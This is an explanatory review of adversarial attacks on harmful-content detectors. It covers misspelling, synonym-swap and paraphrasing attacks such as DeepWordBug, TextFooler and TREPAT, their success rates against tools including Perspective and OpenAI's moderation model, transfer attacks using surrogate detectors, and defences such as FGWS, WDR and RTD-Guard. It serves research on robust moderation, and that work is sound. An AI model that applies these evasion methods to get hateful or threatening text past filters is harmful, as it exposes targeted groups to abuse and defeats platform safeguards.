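# What evasive edits to harmful text have in common, and how detectors can use it to resist unseen attacks

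## How small edits get harmful text past a detector

Social media platforms use machine-learning classifiers to find hate speech, threats, misinformation and extremist material among far more posts than human moderators could read. People who post such material can easily evade the classifiers by changing a few letters, swapping a word for a synonym or rephrasing a sentence, then posting again. Readers still get the same message, but the classifier can change its label from harmful to harmless.

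Researchers call the edited post an adversarial text and the method behind it an adversarial attack. The idea came from image recognition, where pixel changes too slight for a person to notice made a model that had correctly labelled an image "panda" confidently label it "gibbon". Text is more complicated because an attacker can edit letters, words or whole sentences, as Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*. A spelling corrector does nothing about a rephrased sentence, and new attacks keep appearing. An alternative to countering each one separately is to look for what they share. A successful edit keeps the meaning of the original post, and the attacker had a reason to make it only if the detector had caught the original. Much of the recent work on defences relies on both of these facts, and is less useful where either one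 doesn't hold.

### From text to verdict

A harm detector gives a text a score from 0 to 1 and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. It first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. An embedding layer turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector), and further layers combine the vectors into the score. Training sets the numbers in every layer using example texts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. No stage checks meaning directly, so two sentences that mean the same but consist of different tokens are different inputs, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that their scores will match.

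Misspellings are the clearest example of how small edits evade detection. Older word-based detectors have a fixed dictionary and map every word outside it to a single "unknown" token. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* that seven letters allow about eight billion combinations, while a dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words, so almost any misspelling falls outside it. The detector then receives a generic vector instead of the word that marked the text as harmful. In their tests, the kind of typo made little difference, since nearly all typos become the same token. Nor did it help much to enlarge the dictionary from 5,000 to 20,000 words.

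Newer detectors split an unfamiliar word into shorter known pieces, so they lose less information, but they are still sensitive to small edits. In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) tested a range of character edits that people can mostly still read on RoBERTa, a widely used language model of the time, which they had trained to label toxic comments. At their heaviest setting, which altered 80% of the words, inserting symbols inside words lowered the model's performance by about 30 percentage points relative to clean text. Deleting the vowels lowered it by about 15 points, and respelling words by sound lowered it by at most 10.

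Replacing a word with a synonym can change a detector's score because the training examples may include hundreds of hostile posts with one word and hardly any with the other. In *Exploiting Explainability to Design Adversarial Attacks and Evaluate Attack Resilience*, Kumbam, Syed and colleagues (2023) edited a tweet that laid down which household chores belong to women and which to men. When they replaced "always" with "permanently" and "trash" with "rubbish", the verdict went from offensive at 92% to not offensive at 51%. The detector's score had depended partly on words that have nothing to do with what makes the tweet objectionable.

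Rephrasing changes many tokens at once and can remove every word the detector learned to associate with harm. The table shows one mild insult under all three kinds of edit. The scores are invented, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Version | Text | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | You are an idiot and nobody wants you here. | 0.91 | Flagged |
| Character edit | You are an idoit and nobody wants you here. | 0.46 | Passed |
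| Word swap | You are a nitwit and nobody wants you here. | 0.42 | Passed |
| Rephrasing | You aren't very bright, and we'd all be happier if you left. | 0.23 | Passed |

The first two edits leave "nobody wants you here" in place, so the score stays close to the threshold, and a slightly better detector would still have caught them. The rephrasing removes both cues. Some readers may also find it milder than the original, and how often edits preserve meaning is a separate question.

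### The definition of an adversarial text

Write F for the detector, x for the clean text, y for its correct label and x′ for the edited version. In the definition that Chai and colleagues use, x′ is adversarial if three conditions hold:

- F(x) = y: the detector is right about the clean text.
- F(x′) ≠ y: the detector is wrong about the edited text.
- x ~ x′: a person takes the two to be equivalent.

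For images, the last condition means that a person can't tell the two versions apart. Readers can see the difference between "idiot" and "idoit", so for text the condition is that both versions mean the same thing. This rules out replacing a threat with a remark about basketball, which would pass the detector but no longer threaten anyone. The first condition rules out harmful posts that the detector missed from the start, because those are ordinary errors rather than the result of an attack.

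Experimenters often use "adversarial text" more loosely than its definition allows, to mean anything an attack produces, including versions that a detector still classifies correctly. They need this looser sense to talk about the share of adversarial texts that succeed.

### How an attack finds its edits

Attack methods are less varied than they look. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) presents a software library that reproduces 16 published attacks from a shared set of components. Each attack has four parts: a goal, a set of constraints, a set of permitted changes and a search procedure. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) organises its survey of the field the same way, on the grounds that many attacks differ in only one part.

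An attacker tries to make a harm detector give the wrong verdict. If the detector has only two classes, there is just one possible error for each text, whereas with more classes the attacker could aim for any error or a particular one. The permitted edits may be keyboard typos, look-alike characters, synonyms from a thesaurus or whole replacement phrases.

Constraints determine which candidate edits are valid. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) sort these constraints into four kinds, which they illustrate with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the constraint on meaning, and "Shall I compares thee" breaks the one on grammar. Changing "summer's" to "5umm3r's" and garbling other words as well breaks the limit on how many characters can change. "Am I gonna compare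 thee" keeps the meaning and is grammatical, but it breaks the constraint that the edit shouldn't make a reader suspect tampering. Few attackers need to meet all four constraints, since someone who misspells words on purpose doesn't need correct grammar, and someone who paraphrases doesn't need to keep most of the original characters.

The search procedure picks which permitted changes to try, and in what order. Half of the 16 attacks rank the words by their influence on the score and work down the list. Others keep several promising versions of the text, or recombine them over many generations. In tests by Morris and colleagues, the choice of search changed the success rate by a few percentage points at most, while the constraints changed it by about 80. With the constraints held fixed, the elaborate search succeeded on 95% of texts and the simple one on 91%, but the elaborate search used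 over 40 times as many queries to the model. Under strict constraints on meaning and grammar, the rates were 12% and 11%. A reported success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker was allowed to change.

How much the attacker can find out about the detector also matters. In the white-box setting, as Gao and colleagues define it, the attacker has access to the model, including its parameters and how it represents text. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit texts and observe the outputs. Users of a commercial toxicity scorer that runs on a company's servers, for example, have only black-box access.

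Even black-box experiments often give the attacker unrealistic advantages. Eger and Benz argued in 2020 that word swaps and paraphrases were implausible on social media, because finding good ones took knowledge of the training data or the model, or unlimited access to its predictions. They expected ordinary users to insert symbols and misspell words instead. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) tested a more realistic case, limiting the attacker to 50 queries per text because platforms reportedly allow between 10 and 100 posts a day. Under that limit, an established word-replacement attack failed on all of their news articles, which averaged about 700 words, when the detector was BERT (a language model from 2018 that became the standard base for text classifiers). Their own attack, which used freely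 downloadable language models to reword the text, succeeded on 30% of the articles in its simpler form. Paraphrasing therefore no longer takes special skill or thousands of attempts. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that their attack still had an unrealistic advantage, because it used the detector's numerical score, whereas a user normally learns only whether the post went through.

An attacker can also develop edits on one model and use them against another. Gao and colleagues edited texts to fool one neural network, then gave them to differently built networks trained for the same task. The accuracy of those networks fell from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. Keeping a detector's internals secret therefore protects it less than one might hope.

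Four attacks recur in the later experiments, chosen by Chai and colleagues to cover the different levels of edit:

- DeepWordBug, from Gao and colleagues, misspells the words with the most influence on the score.
- TFAdjusted, from Morris and colleagues, swaps influential words for synonyms that pass strict automatic checks on meaning and grammar.
- TREPAT, from Przybyła and colleagues, has a language model reword a text in fragments, breaks the rewordings into small changes and combines these until the verdict flips.
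- ExplainDrive, the name that Chai and colleagues give to the method of Kumbam and colleagues, uses a tool for explaining model decisions to find the decisive words and then edits them at several levels.

### Measuring the damage

Suppose a detector classifies 90 of 100 clean texts correctly. An attacker edits those 90 and gets 36 of them misclassified. The attack success rate is 36 out of 90, or 40%, and lower is better for the defender. The after-attack accuracy covers all 100 texts: the detector is still right on 54, so the figure is 54%. When the attacker tries every correctly classified text, the two are linked:

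after-attack accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Here that gives 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Papers differ slightly in the denominator. Morris and colleagues divide by the number of texts attacked, so a text for which the attack finds no working edit counts as a failure. Chai and colleagues divide by the number of adversarial texts produced. If the attack had found no admissible edit for 10 of the 90 texts, the second method would give 36 out of 80, or 45%.

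The attack success rate can mislead by itself. A detector that flags every text is useless, but attacks on it have a success rate of zero because no edit can change its output. Its after-attack accuracy would reveal the problem, since it would be only 50% on a collection where half the texts are harmful.

In experiments, older detectors did badly by both measures. Gao and colleagues cut a word-based network's accuracy on spam email from 96% to 26% by misspelling about 30 words in messages that averaged 190 words. Chai and colleagues cite a 2024 attack that used look-alike letters and invisible characters to take a hate-speech classifier from 91.8% to 13.1%. In their own tests on a BERT detector trained to spot rumours in tweets, the DeepWordBug attack succeeded 57% of the time, TFAdjusted 58%, TREPAT 44% and ExplainDrive 75%.

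These success rates depend on the attack, detector and data, and may not hold for other combinations. In its original tests, TFAdjusted succeeded only 5% to 15% of the time against BERT, on film and business reviews and on sentence-comparison tasks. The difference may arise because single words matter more in classifying rumours than reviews, or because the two teams set the checks differently. TREPAT also succeeded only 14% of the time against BERT on rumours in its original test (17% in its simpler form), but the attacker had 50 queries and the texts were Twitter threads of about 320 words, whereas the tweets in the later test averaged 21 words.

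The detectors in all these experiments are small and old by current standards, so the figures are best taken as showing how such models fail. But when Przybyła and colleagues also attacked detectors built on Google's larger Gemma models, with two and seven billion parameters, they found them not necessarily more robust than BERT.

### Average case and worst case

A platform faces many attacks at once, and a single success rate can't describe how it will fare. Chai and colleagues propose two summary figures. Let P(D, a) be the performance of detector D under attack a, for instance its after-attack accuracy, and let A be the set of all possible attacks on text. Then:

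Gen(D) = the minimum of P(D, a) over all a in A

Acc(D) = the average of P(D, a) over all a in A

They call the first generalisability and the second accuracy. Acc(D) describes what happens when many people try many different things. Gen(D) describes what happens once somebody discovers the attack that works best and tells the others. The two can move in opposite directions, as these invented after-attack accuracies show for a defence that concentrates on spelling and synonyms:

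| Attack | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 50% | 88% |
| Synonym swap | 52% | 80% |
| Rephrasing | 48% | 36% |
| Mixed edits | 46% | 44% |
| Average | 49% | 62% |
| Minimum | 46% | 36% |

The defence clearly helps on average, but attackers who rephrase the text do better than they did before it was added. A paper that tested only the first two attacks would report only the success.

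In two published experiments, defences produced a milder version of this pattern, making some attacks easier without making the worst case worse. Chai and colleagues tested two defences for a rumour detector. One pulled the vectors of synonyms together, and the other trained the detector on blends of clean and adversarial texts. Both lowered the success rates of three attacks but raised TREPAT's from 44% to about 47%. The worst case still improved, because ExplainDrive was the most damaging attack before and after, and its success rate fell from 75% to 65% under the first defence and to 73% under the second. In the earlier TextAttack paper, Morris and colleagues trained a small sentiment classifier to withstand one synonym attack. Its accuracy rose from 2% to 30% under that attack, but fell from 59% to 53% and from 65% to 56% under two others, and from 77% to 62% on clean text. Its lowest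 accuracy across the five attacks tested still rose.

Nobody can compute either figure exactly, because A has no known limits. For Gen(D), the minimum over four tested attacks cannot be lower than the minimum over all attacks, so every published worst case is an upper bound on the real one. A detector may score well below that bound against an attack designed to defeat it. Acc(D) is an average, and its weights depend on how often each attack occurs on a real platform, which no one knows. Experimenters can only choose a mix of attacks and report the result for that mix.

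## What stays the same across attacks, and how far it holds

According to Chai and colleagues, a defender can make two assumptions without knowing how an attacker edited a post. Invariance 1 is that the edited text means the same as the clean text. Invariance 2 is that the detector had classified the clean text correctly and generally does well on varied inputs. If both hold, the defender can reword the post several times and expect the detector to classify most of the new versions correctly, whether the attacker changed letters, words or whole sentences.

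Chai and colleagues base Invariance 1 on what they call the identical meaning set. If m(x) is the meaning of a text x, the set for a meaning h contains every text with that meaning:

S(h) = {x : m(x) = h}

One example is the set of all texts that threaten to kill the reader. It includes "I want to kill you" and a sweeter version in which the writer would love to send the reader to heaven. It also includes misspelled versions and wordings that nobody has thought of yet, so the idea doesn't depend on a list of known attacks.

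### Definition and self-interest

Both invariances are partly true by definition, because a post for which either one fails doesn't count as an adversarial text. This is little help to a platform, which has to classify every post it receives, including clumsy edits that changed the meaning and harmful texts that the detector would have missed in any wording.

For real posts, the case for the invariances has to rest on what attackers want. Chai and colleagues also argue that an edit is pointless if it loses the message or if the post has already gone through. This argument is plausible but weaker than the definition. A poster only needs the intended readers to get the message, and may settle for a milder version of it. A poster may also disguise a message without ever finding out whether the plain version would have passed.

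Someone has to measure whether the detector does well on varied inputs, because this doesn't follow from the definition or the attacker's interests. Catching one wording is some evidence that the detector would catch others, but the attacker has also just found a wording that it misses.

Under the formula, if a means the same as b, and b the same as c, then a means the same as c. But people who accept each of several small changes as keeping the meaning may not accept the total change. "I hope you get to heaven" could pass for a rewording of the second threat above, but few people would read it as a threat to kill. This matters for any defence that rewords posts, because the meaning has to remain after both the attacker's edit and the defender's. If each edit independently kept the harm in 80% of cases, both together would keep it in only 64%.

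### Do edited texts keep their meaning?

Whether an edit seems to preserve meaning depends partly on how researchers ask the question. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, a widely used attack that swaps influential words for synonyms. Two native English speakers judged 100 test sentences per task, rating each edited sentence as similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the original. Morris and colleagues object to the word "similar" because two sentences that differ by one word look similar even if that word reverses the meaning.

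"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" had human judges rate whether edits by TextFooler and another synonym attack, GeneticAttack, preserved the meaning of film and business reviews. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the paper's proposed minimum of 4. One edit changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". TFAdjusted, the paper's stricter version of TextFooler, raised the average to about 4 but rarely fooled the classifier, whereas TextFooler had succeeded on 85% to 93% of the same reviews. Strict automatic checks also reject some good synonyms, so not all of the lost successes had changed the meaning. But the high success rates in the early literature clearly depended heavily on edits that a careful reader wouldn't accept.

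Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a much larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, in which 378 adults read short reviews. Some reviews were original and others had been edited by one of nine word-swapping attacks. Participants labelled each review as positive or negative without knowing whether it had been edited. They agreed with the official label on 89% of the originals and 72% of the edited texts. The 17-percentage-point gap is a fairer measure of the damage than the 28% disagreement on edited texts, because participants also disagreed with the official label on 11% of the originals.

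People chose the right label only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, for BAE and CLARE, two attacks that use a language model to find words that fit the context. They did so 86% of the time for TextFooler, which wasn't significantly below the figure for the originals. When participants saw both versions side by side, however, they rated how well TextFooler had preserved the meaning at only 2.47 out of 4, and the average for all nine attacks was 2.11. An edit can therefore change much of the meaning without changing the label. A harm detector only has to decide whether a text is harmful, so it can rely on a weaker form of Invariance 1, in which the edited text is still harmful but may not say quite the same thing. This form is likely to hold more often than the strict one.

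People aren't reliably better than algorithms at preserving a text's meaning while editing it to fool a classifier. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), participants edited texts by hand to fool a classifier, and other people then judged the results. Only 58% of the edits that flipped the classifier's label kept the original sentiment. But these participants had no message to get across, so they had less reason to preserve the meaning than someone making a threat would.

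Automatic similarity scores are a poor substitute for human judges. *Cyberbullying Classifiers are Sensitive to Model-Agnostic Perturbations* (Emmery, Kádár and colleagues, 2022) used language models to suggest replacement words for bullying messages. In "I don't get why people like u", one model's first suggestion changed "people like u" to "they want u", and its fifth changed it to "boys hate u". A standard similarity measure scored the two suggestions 0.809 and 0.807, even though the second reverses the meaning. "Like" and "hate" appear in the same kinds of sentence, so a measure that learned from context does not separate them well.

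### Hate speech: the HateBench replication

Film reviews provide little evidence about hate speech, which has a target as well as a tone. A more relevant study, *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026), repeated HateBench, a 2025 study by Shen and colleagues. In both studies, language models wrote hateful texts about 34 identity groups, and the researchers then edited some of these texts with standard attacks. The replication tested the attacks on Google's Perspective, OpenAI's omni-moderation and TweetHate, a freely available detector.

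Becker and colleagues attacked three sets of 120 texts: the original study's selection, a fresh random sample from the same collection, and a sample of newly generated texts. For each combination of attack and detector, they also checked by hand how many of ten successful edits were still equally hateful towards the same group. The table gives the results for the original selection, with the success rate first and the hand count second.

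| Attack | Perspective | omni-moderation | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (misspelling) | 77%, 9 of 10 | 71%, 8 of 10 | 77%, 9 of 10 |
| TextBugger (misspelling and word swaps) | 87%, 7 of 10 | 77%, 8 of 10 | 78%, 10 of 10 |
| PWWS (word swaps) | 93%, 7 of 10 | 86%, 8 of 10 | 88%, 9 of 10 |
| TextFooler (word swaps) | 97%, 8 of 10 | 99%, 7 of 10 | 98%, 9 of 10 |
| TextFooler, leaving names of groups alone | 86%, 10 of 10 | 83%, 10 of 10 | 92%, 9 of 10 |
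| Paraphrasing | 85%, 3 of 10 | 92%, 7 of 10 | 88%, 8 of 10 |

TextFooler had the highest success rate against every detector, and the attacks ranked much the same on the fresh sample. Success rates were lower there, by about six percentage points on average for Perspective and TweetHate. Shen and colleagues had selected their texts with a lower threshold for OpenAI's model than the one they used to judge success, so 6 of the 120 texts counted as evading that model before anyone had edited them. These texts violate Invariance 2, which the experiment was supposed to guarantee. Becker and colleagues suspect that Shen's selection was unusually easy to attack for this reason, although with only 120 texts some of the difference in success rates may be chance.

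A September 2024 version of OpenAI's newer model resisted the attacks slightly better than the model in the original study. On the same texts, five of the six attacks succeeded less often, by about 2 to 13 percentage points, while TextFooler's success rate rose from 97% to 99%. Even simple misspellings got 71% of those texts past the newer model, and 67% of the texts in the fresh sample.

Most misspellings and word swaps kept the message, and those that didn't had usually replaced the name of the group. Paraphrases kept it least often. Of the ten that got past Perspective, five no longer targeted the same group and at least four were no longer hateful (the paper's table implies six). In the replication, the paraphrases that fooled the other two detectors kept the message better, but Shen and colleagues had found only 35% to 44% of paraphrases as hateful as the originals, depending on the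 detector. The paraphraser was BLOOMZ-3B, a small model by current standards, and Becker and colleagues suspect that its safety training toned the texts down. A stronger model without such training would probably keep more of the hostility.

We can estimate how often an attack gets the intended message through by multiplying its success rate by the share of successful edits that are still equally hateful. Against Perspective, this gives about 77% for TextFooler (97% × 0.8) and about 25% for paraphrasing (85% × 0.3). These figures are rough, since three out of ten is compatible with a true share anywhere from 7% to 65%.

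A detector is right to let through a paraphrase that is no longer hateful. If experimenters count such texts as successful attacks, they make detectors look worse than they are, and they may score a defence higher for flagging harmless texts.

### Who has to understand the message

Whether two sentences have the "same meaning" can depend on the reader. Almost everyone reads a misspelling like "idoit" the same way, but slang is understood less uniformly. Emmery and colleagues mention "karen" and "simp" as insults that spread quickly online. To someone who knows the usage, "don't be such a karen" means the same as a plainer insult. Someone who doesn't know it sees a woman's name in a sentence that makes no obvious sense. The two sentences therefore belong to one identical meaning set only for readers who know the slang.

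The people who label training data may be outsiders who don't recognize a group's coded insults. If they mark one as harmless, a detector trained on their labels will let it through, and the miss won't count as an error on a test set labeled by the same people.

Readers' knowledge of the language also affects some of their judgments. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, proficiency in English had no effect on whether people chose the right label, but native speakers gave lower ratings for preservation of meaning than people with limited working proficiency did. Participants with professional proficiency suspected tampering in 65% of the edited texts, compared with 55% to 57% in the other two groups.

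Whether suspicion hurts the attacker depends on the audience. Participants thought a computer had altered 60% of the edited reviews, against 21% of the originals, and Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that many attacks would fail in practice because readers would find the text odd. That seems right for phishing or fake news, which have to convince strangers, but less so for hate speech among people who already agree with it. Morris and colleagues make the comparison with illegally copied PDFs, whose readers know someone has altered the file and don't care. Sympathetic readers of a hateful post can likewise tolerate strange spelling, so the attacker has less reason to limit the edits.

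Researchers increasingly use language models to judge whether a text is hateful. Becker and colleagues used GPT-5-mini for their newly generated texts, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of the 900 texts they compared. In about half of the disagreements, the model labeled a text hateful and people labeled it not hateful. On the texts from the original study, the model was much less accurate for texts about Asian or Black people than for texts about Christians or Mormons. Results that rely on such a judge are affected by these differences.

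### When the detector never caught an original

Taken literally, Invariance 2 describes someone editing a harmful text and reposting it after the detector flags the original. Many evasive posts don't arise that way, but a defence that rewords posts only requires that the detector can recognise the message in plainer words, however the post came about.

Becker and colleagues tested one such case. The attacker trains a copy of the target detector, edits texts until the copy passes them, and then submits them to the target. The target never receives this attacker's unedited texts, but it would have flagged them, so Invariance 2 holds in that sense. On the original selection of texts, between 20% and 60% of the edits that evaded the copy also evaded the target.

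Emmery and colleagues went further and edited messages without checking whether the edits changed any detector's output. They used a simple classifier, trained on data from a different platform, to pick the one to three words in each message that seemed most important, and language models to suggest replacements. The share of bullying messages that a BERT detector caught still fell from 54% to between 38% and 44%, depending on which language model suggested the replacements. Some of that drop isn't successful evasion, because replacements such as "hate" for "like" can change what a message says.

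The 54% is more damaging to Invariance 2 than the fall, because it means the detector missed almost half of the bullying messages before anyone had edited them. Those messages had no original, real or hypothetical, that the detector caught, so a defence that recovers the plain wording would recover a text that the detector also misses.

More recent detectors have the same weakness on some kinds of text. Becker and colleagues measured F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a detector misses hateful texts or flags harmless ones. Perspective scored 0.93 and omni-moderation 0.94 on texts written by GPT-3.5, but they scored only 0.48 and 0.52 on hate speech written by people. The scores on human-written text are lower than those in the original study, by 0.1 or more for most detectors, and they depend on the chosen threshold, so the exact figures may be unreliable. Even so, it is hard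 to claim that these detectors generally do well on varied inputs.

Real evasive spelling also looks different from what most experiments produce. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) extracted more than 600,000 respellings, such as "republikan" and "de-pres-sion", from 18 million sentences that people had written online. They then checked which machine-made variants of five common offensive words at least 50 Reddit commenters had used. Commenters had used 52% of the variants from the TextBugger attack and none of the 31 from DeepWordBug. In a collection of news comments, with a longer list of words, the shares were 7% for TextBugger and 0.3% for DeepWordBug. An attack that drew on the human respellings scored 82% on Reddit and 56% in the news comments, but it had an advantage because people had already written every spelling it used.

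Without spelling correction, these human respellings got 71% to 82% of harmful texts past BERT and 78% to 93% past RoBERTa. Most have an obvious plain version, so Invariance 2 can hold for them even if the writer never tried that version. Invariance 1 is less certain. For example, "DemocRATs" adds an insult to "Democrats", and a defence that restored the usual spelling would remove the insult.

Coded vocabulary is harder to handle. Social media users write "unalive" instead of "kill" or "suicide" because they expect a filter to react to the usual words, a practice known as algospeak. A detector would probably recognise the plain version, but recovering it requires knowledge of the code. If a term is missing from a language model's training data, the model may copy it into every rewording or misinterpret it. Once annotators have labelled enough examples, the next detector can learn the term,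 but people who want to avoid detection move on to another. Emmery and colleagues point out that training collections would have to expand constantly to keep up.

Invariance 2 fails completely for hostility that was never explicit. Becker and colleagues summarise two relevant benchmarks from 2026. SoftHateBench consists of hostile arguments that comply with platforms' written policies, and many systems that detect explicit hate fail on them. On SEAHateCheck, systems persistently failed on slang and implicit hate in Southeast Asian languages with little training data. The arguments in SoftHateBench aren't disguised versions of cruder sentences, so rewording them faithfully produces more arguments of the same kind, which the detector is likely to miss as well.

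### Legibility, sound and the number of edits

Some defences rely on properties that are narrower than meaning but easier to compute. The broadest of these is legibility, which means that the intended readers can make out the words. Every attack must preserve it, even one that removes all the vowels. However, legibility is of little use to the defender, because harmless posts are legible too and no simple formula predicts what a person can read.

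Similar sound is more practical. Le and colleagues describe human respellings as having "similar sound, similar meaning, different spelling", and found such respellings with an extended version of Soundex, an old method for indexing surnames. Soundex keeps the first letter of a word, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. The extended version also treats look-alike symbols as letters, such as "@" as "a", and can keep more than one letter at the start. Two words count as variants if they share a code and differ by only a few single-character changes.

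The method has predictable gaps. "To" and "two" sound the same but mean different things, and "gabrage" looks like "garbage" but doesn't sound like it. Le and colleagues argue that such scrambled spellings can distort the meaning, although many readers would probably still recognise the word. The method also doesn't help against synonyms or paraphrases, because they needn't sound or look like the original words.

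The number of edits is the easiest property to measure. In the HateBench replication, attacks that changed single words or characters altered an average of 10% to 27% of the words, depending on the attack, the detector and the set of texts. A small edit doesn't guarantee the same meaning, since changing one word can make a harmful text harmless or the reverse. A paraphrase can also keep the message while changing nearly every word. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no link between the number of changed words and whether people still chose the right label, though larger edits made texts less clear.

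Many edits also leave statistical traces, such as unusually rare words, but these traces depend on the attack method, and a poster can avoid them without losing anything.

| Property | Attacks it covers | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The edited text means the same as the clean text (Invariance 1) | Most misspellings, careful word swaps, good paraphrases | Swaps that reverse the meaning or change the target; weak paraphrasers; respellings that add an insult; coded words, for outsiders |
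| The edited text is still harmful, even if some of the meaning has changed | The same attacks, and some looser word swaps | Paraphrases that lose the hostility; single words that decide whether a text is harmful |
| The detector caught the clean text, or would have (Invariance 2, first part) | Edits after a rejection; edits in advance to a plainly harmful text | Texts that the detector misses in any wording; hostility that was never explicit |
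| The detector does well on varied inputs (Invariance 2, second part) | Any attack, if the detector is good on that kind of text | Human-written hate speech and small bullying collections in the tests above; new slang |
| The intended readers can make out the words | All attacks | Doesn't separate evasive posts from harmless ones; hard to compute |
| The edited words look or sound like the original ones | Misspellings, look-alike symbols, respelling by sound | Synonyms, paraphrases, coded words; different words that happen to sound alike |
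| The attacker changed only a few characters or words | Misspellings, word swaps | Paraphrases; texts that were evasive from the start |

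## Detecting that a text has been tampered with

A tamper detector checks whether somebody has edited a text to mislead a model, whatever the text says. It looks for marks unrelated to the message, which a poster may leave by adding typos or swapping in synonyms. Automatic attacks keep only the edits that move the classifier's score, so they produce an unusual selection of words. If every attack searches this way, the edited texts might all share certain traces, including those from attacks that nobody has invented yet.

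Researchers have proposed several such traces and tested them mostly on film reviews and news articles, where the attacked classifier labels sentiment or topic instead of harm.

### Rare words

In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) counted how often words occurred in a classifier's training data. In IMDb film reviews, the words that the PWWS attack replaced had a mean natural-log frequency of 6.9, and their replacements had 4.4, a drop from roughly 1,000 occurrences to 80. GeneticAttack's replacements were rarer than the originals by a similar factor.

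This gap is really a trace of synonym substitution, not of optimisation. When Mozes and colleagues replaced randomly chosen words with randomly chosen synonyms, the gap was even larger (7.6 versus 3.4). Most synonyms of a common word are rarer than the word itself, so anyone who replaces words using a thesaurus will produce the same pattern, even if they aren't trying to fool a classifier.

The detection method, frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS), therefore also checks whether the rare words affect the verdict:

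1. Find the words in the text X that are rarer than a set threshold.
2. Replace each one with its most frequent synonym, if that is more common than the word itself. Call the result X′.
3. Run the classifier on both versions. If its confidence in the original label y falls by more than a second threshold γ, flag the text: f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ.

In one example, PWWS replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous" in "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy". The classifier then classified the review as negative with 56% confidence. FGWS restored "smart" and "sweet", and the confidence in "negative" fell to about 0.1%.

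Mozes and colleagues set γ so that FGWS would flag at most 10% of clean texts in a validation set. On IMDb reviews, FGWS caught 76% of PWWS's adversarial texts and 82% of GeneticAttack's, and wrongly flagged 9% of clean texts. On single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), it caught 66% and 57%, and wrongly flagged 11% of clean texts.

FGWS works less well when the replacement words are common, as they often are with BAE, because its language model tends to produce ordinary words. In *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022) measured an F1 score of 0.90 for FGWS against PWWS on IMDb reviews, but only 0.66 against BAE. Avoiding rare words does weaken some attacks, however. When Mozes and colleagues allowed only replacements about as common as the original words, the attacks had fewer candidates and did substantially worse, though someone who rewords a post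 by hand doesn't have this shortage.

### Words with too much influence

Mosca and colleagues looked at how the classifier's output changes when a word disappears. They replace one word at a time with an "unknown" token and record how far the label given to the full text still leads its closest rival. If y* is that label and f gives the classifier's raw score for each label, then the word-level differential reaction (WDR) for the word xᵢ is:

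WDR(xᵢ) = f(x without xᵢ)_y* − the highest f(x without xᵢ)_y among the other labels y

A negative value means that removing a single word changed the classifier's verdict. The table gives the values for a negative review and for an edited version that was classified as positive. The attack changed "worst trash" to "tough trash" and "sick joke" to "silly joke".

| Word removed | Original review | Edited review |
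|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Many words in the original review support the correct verdict, so removing any one of them doesn't change the verdict, but the wrong verdict on the edited review depends on a few replacements. Mosca and colleagues sort the values for all the words in a text and give the list to a second classifier, which they trained on 1,500 clean reviews and 1,500 edited by PWWS.

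This detector also recognised other word-swapping attacks without retraining. Its F1 score was 0.92 against PWWS, 0.94 against TextFooler, 0.89 against a genetic attack and 0.88 against BAE. This is good evidence that these attacks leave a similar trace even though they choose words differently. Mosca and colleagues expected misspellings to leave a similar trace too, but didn't test them.

WDR does worse on short texts because a few words often determine the classifier's output, even in unedited text. On brief reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, its F1 score against PWWS fell to 0.74. Even when Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, trained WDR on those reviews, its accuracy was only 56% to 77%, depending on the classifier, compared with 50% for guessing. Social media posts are often short too, so these figures are probably a better guide to moderation than those for long reviews.

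Lowering the detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.15 let Mosca and colleagues catch 98% of adversarial texts instead of 95%, but false alarms on clean texts rose from about 11% to 18%.

### Words that look substituted

WDR needs examples of known attacks for training, and it runs the classifier once for every word. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids both requirements by reusing part of ELECTRA, a language model released in 2020. During ELECTRA's training, one network replaces some of the words in ordinary sentences with plausible alternatives, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell which words are replacements. Word-swapping attacks also put replacements into ordinary sentences, so *RTD-Guard* uses the discriminator without further training.

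The method has four steps:

1. The discriminator gives every token in the text x a probability of being a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities, which gives a second version xᵐ.
3. It queries the classifier twice, once with each version, and compares the confidence in the label c that the classifier gave to x.
4. It squares the difference, S = (f(x)_c − f(xᵐ)_c)², and flags the text if S is above 0.09. That corresponds to a shift of 0.3 in confidence.

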